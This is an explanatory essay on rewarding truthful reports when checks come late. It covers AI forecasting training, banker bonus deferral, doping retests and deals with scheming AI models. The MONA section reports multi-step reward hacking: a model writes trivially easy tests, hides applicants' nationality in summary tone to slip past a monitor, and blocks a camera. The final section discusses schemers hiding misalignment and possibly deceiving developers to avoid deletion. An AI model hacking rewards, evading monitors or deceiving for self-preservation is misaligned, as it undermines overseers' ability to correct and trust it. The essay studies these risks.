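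The model trained on each question only once, because on a second pass it would already have been rewarded for the right answer and could memorize the outcome instead of learning to forecast it.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. FutureWorld does this by design, but its models could look up betting odds on the web, so some of their skill may have come from the bettors.

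### Questions with distant answers

Training on questions whose answers are already known removes the wait but limits how far ahead the forecasts can reach. A model whose knowledge ends 18 months ago can train on forecasts up to 18 months ahead without having already seen the answers. Training on ten-year forecasts would require a model that had learned nothing about the past ten years, and such a model would know little about the present.

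In practice, the time between forecast and outcome has been much shorter, at one day in FutureWorld and from days to several weeks in the 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues. Neither study shows whether forecasting skill carries over to questions that take years to resolve. Forecasting next week's events depends mostly on attention to recent news, which may help little with a ten-year question.

Chandak and colleagues come closest to providing evidence on this. They report that training made their model's long-term predictions much more consistent with one another. A model is inconsistent if, for example, it gives an event a 40% chance of happening by 2028 but only 30% by 2030. Consistency is necessary for good forecasts but far from sufficient, since a model that answers 50% to both questions is consistent but provides no useful information.

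They also found better calibration on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is more encouraging for truthful reporting, because it suggests that the model learned something general about when to be confident. But those benchmarks have known answers. A direct test would ask a trained model questions that resolve in three years, store its answers and score them then.

### Rewards for influencing the check

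Some researchers object to training on distant outcomes even when the verdicts arrive. If an agent's reward depends on a check at the end of a long task, training can teach it to influence the check in its own favour. For example, an agent might write an optimistic report in January and, as part of the same task, choose the data that will be used to judge it in June. The final reward would reinforce both steps, though neither looks suspicious alone.

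*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and demonstrates it in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld.

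In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, by describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The third setting was a simple grid game in which the agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice.

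Their alternative, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), rewards each action only for

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards have no effect on earlier actions, so training gives the agent no reason to write easy tests now in order to pass them later. In all three settings, agents trained this way did not learn the multi-step hack. The programming agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary one but wrote better programs.

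The approval must not depend on the real outcome. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, and the hidden nationality signals returned. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about the kind of hindsight feedback used in RLHS. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the grid game, also notes that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

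A considerable drawback of MONA is that an agent trained this way will not learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer cannot see. The paper's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattery. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose worst behaviour developers could probably still detect and correct.

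MONA leaves the late verdict out of the agent's training, so it has the same weakness as scoring steps with a judge model, which is that the agent learns to make reports that look right today. A developer might use late verdicts to find out which overseers judged well, then rely on them for approval. The agent would still have a weak incentive to influence the verdicts, because the verdicts would determine who judges it next.

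Whether the objection applies depends on what the model can influence. A model that trains on past events cannot change them, so the main risk is leaked answers, and discarding the verdicts would lose a lot for little protection. The objection is much stronger for an agent that recommends experiments, runs them and writes the code that scores them. Its developer could keep the late verdict in training and still remove much of the danger by having someone other than the agent write the scoring code.

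## Waiting for a better check, and keeping the reporter within reach

A developer who waits before scoring an agent's work often has better evidence, and employers and regulators have the same reason to wait. For example, a loan that looked sound in its first year may default in its third. Economists call the person or organisation that relies on a report the principal. A principal who can choose when to check has to weigh the better evidence against the weaker effect of a later penalty.

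Suppose a check after one year catches 40% of false reports and a check after three years catches 70%. For a reporter with an annual discount factor of 0.9, the discounted expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 of the full penalty with the early check and 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.51 with the late one, so the late check deters more. With a discount factor of 0.7, the figures are 0.28 and 0.24, so the early check deters slightly more. The two checks deter equally at a discount factor of about 0.76, close to the 0.74 that Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for Italian offenders. Present bias again cancels out, because it reduces both penalties by the same proportion.

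Later evidence can also protect honest reporters, which strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the early check wrongly condemns 15% of honest reports and the late one only 5%. The deterrent is the extra risk of being condemned that comes from lying, which is now 25 percentage points with the early check and 65 with the late one. Even the reporter with a factor of 0.7 then expects to lose more by lying under the late check, at 0.22 of the penalty against 0.18.

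The principal has to choose between an early check and a late one only if it can check just once. Checking after one year and again after three catches the same 70% of false reports, but more than half of the penalties come early. The table gives the expected weight of the penalty when no honest report fails a check.

| Annual discount factor | Check after 1 year | Check after 3 years | Both checks |
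|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

### When to pay a bonus

The same reasoning applies to bonuses. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) work out when an employer should pay someone whose actions have effects that appear only over time. Their 2019 working paper gives examples such as a credit rating, which becomes easier to judge as the loan ages, and research that leads to patents or citations years later.

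Suppose an analyst gains 1 by filing a false report, and her employer pays a bonus only if the report passes a check. If the check comes after one year, a liar loses the bonus 40% of the time, so the bonus has to be worth at least 2.5 to her today. If it comes after three years, a liar loses the bonus 70% of the time, so it only has to be worth 1.43 today. But the analyst discounts the bonus for each year she waits. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the employer has to promise 2.78 after one year or 1.96 after three. With a factor of 0.7, the amounts are 3.57 and 4.16, so waiting no longer saves money.

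In the general version, the employer pays only for the result that points most strongly to good work. The paper measures how informative that result is at time *T* by

*I*(*T*) = 1 − (chance of the result after bad work) / (chance of the result after good work).

When honest reports always pass, this is simply the share of false reports that the check catches. The best date for a single bonus is the one that maximises

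*d*^*T* × *I*(*T*),

where *d* is the employee's annual discount factor relative to the employer's. The employer should keep waiting while *I* grows by a larger percentage than the employee's extra discounting takes away. For example, if 40% of the false reports still undetected come to light each year, the best date is about three and a half years after the report when *d* is 0.9, and about 1.7 years when *d* is 0.7.

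Good job offers elsewhere shorten the wait. An analyst who could easily leave may require a package worth 2 whatever the employer does. With that package, a check that catches half of all lies lowers a liar's expected pay by 1. Under the same assumptions, such a check is possible after about 1.4 years, and the employer gains nothing by waiting longer. If evidence arrives in bursts, the cheapest contract may have two payments, an early one mainly to match the outside offer and a late one to make use of the later evidence.

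These results assume that the employee makes one hidden choice at the start, that the employer can commit to the contract, and that the employee can lose the bonus but never has to pay the employer. They also assume that the employee is more impatient than the employer. If they were equally patient, delaying the bonus would cost the employer nothing, and the employer would hold it until the last evidence was in.

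Evidence never gets worse over time, because an employer who has the whole history can always ignore the latest part of it. But this holds only if somebody keeps the history. If records are likely to disappear, the employer should pay sooner.

### Judging several reports together

Waiting can also help when no single report ever becomes easier to judge. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who can't observe each other's effort and get only an imperfect signal of it. It compares three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and faster release of the information that has built up. If the partners could observe each other perfectly, all three would have the same effect. With imperfect signals, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier to sustain, but when the rate is already low, shorter periods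 and faster release make it harder.

Mistaken sanctions hurt honest reporters, and one threat can deter several lies. Suppose a check fails 20% of honest reports and 60% of false ones, and each lie gains 1. If the principal judges each report separately, a lie raises the chance of a sanction by 40 percentage points, so the sanction has to be 2.5 to offset the gain. An honest reporter then loses an average of 0.5 per report to mistaken sanctions.

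Now suppose the principal waits for three reports and imposes a sanction only if all three fail. Three honest reports all fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If one is a lie, the probability is 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024. The lie adds 0.016, so the sanction has to be 62.5. An honest reporter still loses 0.008 × 62.5 = 0.5 on average through mistakes, but that loss now covers all three reports, so the loss per report is a third of what it was before. The sanction deters two or three lies even more strongly, because the chance that all three reports fail rises faster than the number of lies.

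The principal must keep the early results secret. If the reporter learned that her first report had passed, she would know that she could no longer be sanctioned, and she could safely lie in the other two. An honest first report passes 80% of the time, so she would often have this opportunity.

The scheme needs a sanction 25 times as large as before, and each further report in the group multiplies it by five. In a partnership the sanction is the end of cooperation, which is a large enough loss only for people who care a lot about the future, so the result depends on a low interest rate. My example also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If a single flaw in the check causes all of an honest reporter's work to fail, grouping her reports doesn't protect her.

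A different pooling rule can leave room for occasional lies. Suppose the principal collects 100 reports and imposes a sanction if at least 40 fail. A reporter who is always honest almost never reaches 40 failures, and one who always lies almost always does. But a reporter who lies in 25 reports expects only 30 failures and avoids the sanction about 99% of the time. Such a rule catches habitual liars but does little to keep any particular report truthful.

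Pooling makes anticipation more effective and reinforcement less effective. A reporter who understands the rule can see that every lie adds to her risk of a sanction. A reporter who learns only from experience would be sanctioned after one in 125 groups of entirely honest reports and one in 42 groups containing a single lie, and she couldn't tell from the sanction which report caused it.

### Reporters who leave

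Better evidence is no use if the reporter has left or cannot pay. The chance that she can still be sanctioned works like a second discount factor. In the earlier example, the reporter has a discount factor of 0.9 and the check can come after one year or three. If 10% of reporters leave each year and escape all sanctions, the late check still deters more, because its discounted expected sanction is 0.37 of the penalty, compared with 0.32 for the early check. If 20% leave each year, the early check deters more, at 0.29 compared with 0.26.

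A principal who looked only at average staff turnover would overestimate how well a late sanction deters false reports, because people choose when to leave. An employee who has filed a false report has more reason than her honest colleagues to leave before the check, and one who already plans to leave has more reason to lie.

Limitation periods, the legal deadlines for bringing a claim, set a date after which the principal can no longer penalize the reporter. They spare honest people from keeping records and worrying indefinitely, and they prevent disputes over decayed evidence. But if the deadline falls before good evidence arrives, the principal can't act on that evidence. If the law in the example barred any sanction after two years, the 70% check would deter nobody. The American tax rule avoids part of this problem by having no deadline for fraudulent returns, the ones a filer has most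 reason to hide.

The principal can also withhold some money until the check is done. The Bank of England's *Remuneration* (2025) distinguishes two ways to cut a bonus retrospectively. Malus reduces a bonus before it vests, meaning before the employee becomes entitled to it. Clawback makes the employee return money that has already vested or been paid.

Money held back is much easier to take than money already paid, because the employer just doesn't pay it. With clawback, the employer may have to find a former employee, win a dispute and hope that she hasn't spent the money. If it succeeds only half the time, a clawback of £100,000 deters about as much as £50,000 of malus due on the same date. But holding money back is more expensive, because the employer has to do it to everyone. An honest employee with an annual discount factor of 0.9 values £100 due in four years at about £66 and will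 want more pay to compensate. Clawback lets her have the money at once, though she may hesitate to spend it.

### Bankers' bonuses

Banks have used both methods on a large scale since the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators blamed short-term bonuses for encouraging excessive risks. A trader who books a profit on a risky position implicitly reports that the profit is real, and nobody may be able to check that for years. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that the bonus rules applied to 1,746 employees at Barclays alone.

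British rules now require much less deferral than they did. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used to require the highest-paid senior managers to wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonus, with nothing vesting in the first three. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, there was also an additional retention period of six to twelve months. In October 2025 the PRA cut the minimum to four years for everyone covered, and the money can vest in equal yearly parts. In the EU, the Capital Requirements Directive sets a minimum of four years, or five for senior managers of significant banks.

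The PRA's rules (2025) require banks to defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a large bonus and 60% of anything above that. On a bonus of £1 million, the bank must defer £468,000 and can release £117,000 of it each year. If a failure is discovered after three and a half years, only £117,000 is still unpaid. Under the old rules for top managers, at least £480,000 would still have been unpaid.

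For the rest, the bank must rely on clawback. It must be able to reclaim the whole bonus for at least seven years after the award, even from someone who has left. For senior managers, it can extend this to at least ten years if an investigation has begun. The Bank of England also applies malus and clawback to buy-outs, which are payments a new employer makes to replace the bonus a banker gives up by moving. Otherwise a banker could avoid the consequences of a late finding by changing jobs.

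The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) gives rare figures on how long bad decisions take to surface. In its internal analysis, 70% of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half did within three. This contradicts one consultation respondent, who had proposed a three-year minimum, arguing that most bad outcomes appear by then.

These figures allow a rough test of the deadline. Moving a payment from three years to four raises the chance of discovery in time from at most 50% to 70%, which outweighs the extra discounting for any banker with an annual discount factor above about 0.71. Moving it from four years to seven could raise the chance to at most 100%, so it would add deterrence only for bankers with a factor above about 0.89. The PRA's figures presumably leave out undiscovered failures, but including them would lower all the percentages in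 the same proportion and leave the comparison unchanged.

So four years is a defensible date for a single payment, but the rule allows yearly payments, and most of the deferred money will have been paid out by the time a typical failure surfaces. The PRA accepts that a shorter deferral makes failures more likely to emerge too late. It relies on other tools to limit this risk, such as expecting banks to freeze unvested bonuses while they investigate someone and allowing them to cut bonuses from other years. Both work best on people who are still at the bank.

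### Why longer deferral can backfire

None of these figures show whether deferral makes bankers more careful, because the PRA measured how long failures take to discover. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt on theoretical grounds that deferral reliably prevents failures. In their model, bankers take excessive risks because shareholders want them to. Shareholders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, so they can borrow cheaply and keep the gains, and they design bonuses to encourage risk. A rule about when to pay a bonus doesn't remove that motive, and the bank can change whatever the rule doesn't cover, such as the size of the bonus. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Colonnello and others as evidence that banks do this.

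Whether moderate deferral helps depends on the banker's other job offers. If she could earn a package worth 2 elsewhere, the bank must keep hers worth 2. When the rule makes the bank pay later, more of her bad decisions surface before she is paid, so she has more to lose by being careless. If she has no good alternative, the bank can respond to the better evidence by offering a smaller bonus, which may leave her incentive to be careful no stronger than before. In that case the effect depends on how quickly different kinds of failure come to light.

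Very long deferral always backfires in the model. Bankers heavily discount bonuses paid so late, which makes rewarding careful risk management so expensive that shareholders settle for less care. Hoffmann and colleagues prefer capital requirements, which make shareholders put up more of their own money and therefore lose more when a risk goes wrong. They would add moderate deferral for bankers with good outside offers.

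The conclusion depends on staff doing what shareholders want. If a trader hides losses from the shareholders as well, both the bank and the regulator want to expose him, and the simpler reasoning about late checks applies. Employees who make false reports are often deceiving shareholders too, so the model is a stronger objection to using deferral against risk-taking in general than to using it against lying.

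Evidence on pay supports part of the theory. A 2014 study by Gopalan and colleagues found that executives wait longer for their pay in firms with more growth opportunities and more research, where results presumably take longer to appear. But the study describes how firms set pay and doesn't show how people respond to it. A test of deterrence could compare bankers just inside and just outside the British rules, which exempt those earning up to £660,000 whose variable pay is no more than 33% of the total. Banks could spoil the comparison by adjusting pay to keep people exempt.

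### Stored samples from athletes

Anti-doping authorities can keep urine and blood samples from the Olympic Games for up to ten years and test them again with methods that didn't exist when the athletes competed. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games used methods that could detect steroids for longer after an athlete took them, and dozens of athletes lost their medals as a result.

Storing athletes' samples avoids much of the trade-off between accuracy and delay. The laboratory still tests every sample when it is collected, so the later test adds to the early one. Officials already have the sample, so they don't need a retired athlete's cooperation to get the evidence. The athlete also can't know which substances a laboratory will be able to detect eight years later.

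Officials may be able to prove doping long after they can punish it effectively. They can reassign a medal, but a ban means little to an athlete who has retired, and sponsors may already have paid for years of fame. A late verdict can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. In 2017 Usain Bolt lost a relay gold medal from 2008 because a retest found a banned stimulant in a teammate's sample.

The list of lost medals proves that storing samples catches dopers, but not that it deters doping, because the list contains only athletes whom the risk of a retest failed to deter. A rise in positive retests could mean better laboratories or more doping, and a fall to zero could mean that everyone had stopped doping or that dopers had switched to substances no laboratory could detect.

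For a young athlete, the deterrent may be weak. Suppose a retest after eight years catches half of those whom the first test missed. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the threat of the retest carries about a third of the weight of a certain, immediate penalty. With a factor of 0.74, it carries less than 5%. Showing that retests deter doping would require a comparison, for instance between sports that began to store samples at different times, using a measure of doping that doesn't depend on the stored samples.

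### Promises to a retired model

A language model that gives a false answer may be retired before anyone can check the answer. Its developer can use the result of the check to train a successor, but that doesn't affect the old model. The old model has no salary to withhold, it can't be embarrassed in front of colleagues, and its developer may never run it again. For a late consequence to shape its answer, the model would have to foresee the consequence, believe it would happen and care about it.

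In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose rewarding AI systems for honesty on this basis. They imagine a company in 2028 that has fully automated software engineering and can't tell whether its newest model is a schemer, an AI that secretly works against its developers. Developers might pay such a model to reveal its misalignment, as Buck (2025) summarises the idea in *Linkpost*. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one may have no better option.

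The model's choice resembles the honesty condition with the signs reversed. Suppose a schemer thinks that staying hidden gives it a 5% chance of something it values at 100, so hiding is worth 5 on average. If the developer promises it something it values at 20 for confessing, it should confess only if it thinks the developer is more than 25% likely to keep the promise. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* considers the case for such offers extremely strong for AIs that would gain little from resources beyond a modest share, because a tiny part of humanity's future resources would satisfy them.

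Writing the promise is easier than getting a model to believe it. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, so a model may reasonably take the offer for another test. It usually can't contact a lawyer, check the date or find out whether the company kept its last promise. Another comment on the proposal suggests giving the model a demonstrably private place to think the offer over, since even considering a confession could expose the model. That would help only if the model believed the space was private.

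Delay makes this worse. If the schemer thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the company will close, change its mind or lose track of the promise, a reward of 20 due in two years is worth 12.8 to it, and one due in ten years is worth about 2.1. It would accept the first offer and reject the second even if it were perfectly patient. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, rather than making people's long-term commitments more credible.

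Some confessions will be hard to verify quickly. If a model claims that it has been giving subtly bad research advice, experts may need years to check whether this is true, and a developer who pays immediately may reward an invented confession. The developer could pay a little at once and more after a later check, much as an employer pays on two dates when some evidence arrives late.

Some of these rewards require keeping the model. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who has them can run the model again. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act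 on those preferences.

Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights lets it reach a retired model, but doesn't by itself reward honesty, because the company keeps the weights whatever the model said. The commitment might remove one reason to lie, if a model would otherwise deceive its developers to avoid deletion. To reward truthful answers, Anthropic would need to add something conditional, such as running the old model again for a purpose the model had chosen if its answers proved correct. Threatening to delete the weights of a model that lied would break the commitment and give a model that had already lied another reason to hide it.

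It is also unclear whether a model would value any of this. A model may say it wants to continue existing only because its training text is full of characters who want that. Even a model with real goals might care about something in the world and not care whether its own weights survive. For such a model, a donation to its chosen cause might be a better reward, and it wouldn't require anyone to run the model again.

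A bank worries that the banker will be gone when the verdict arrives, but in these deals the model has reason to worry that the developer will be gone. The developer could set the money aside in advance, as employers do to deal with departing staff. An independent trustee could hold it and pay it out according to a published rule once the check was complete, even if the developer had gone bankrupt. The model would still have to believe that the trustee was real, which it might do more readily if its training text included reports of earlier payments to other models.
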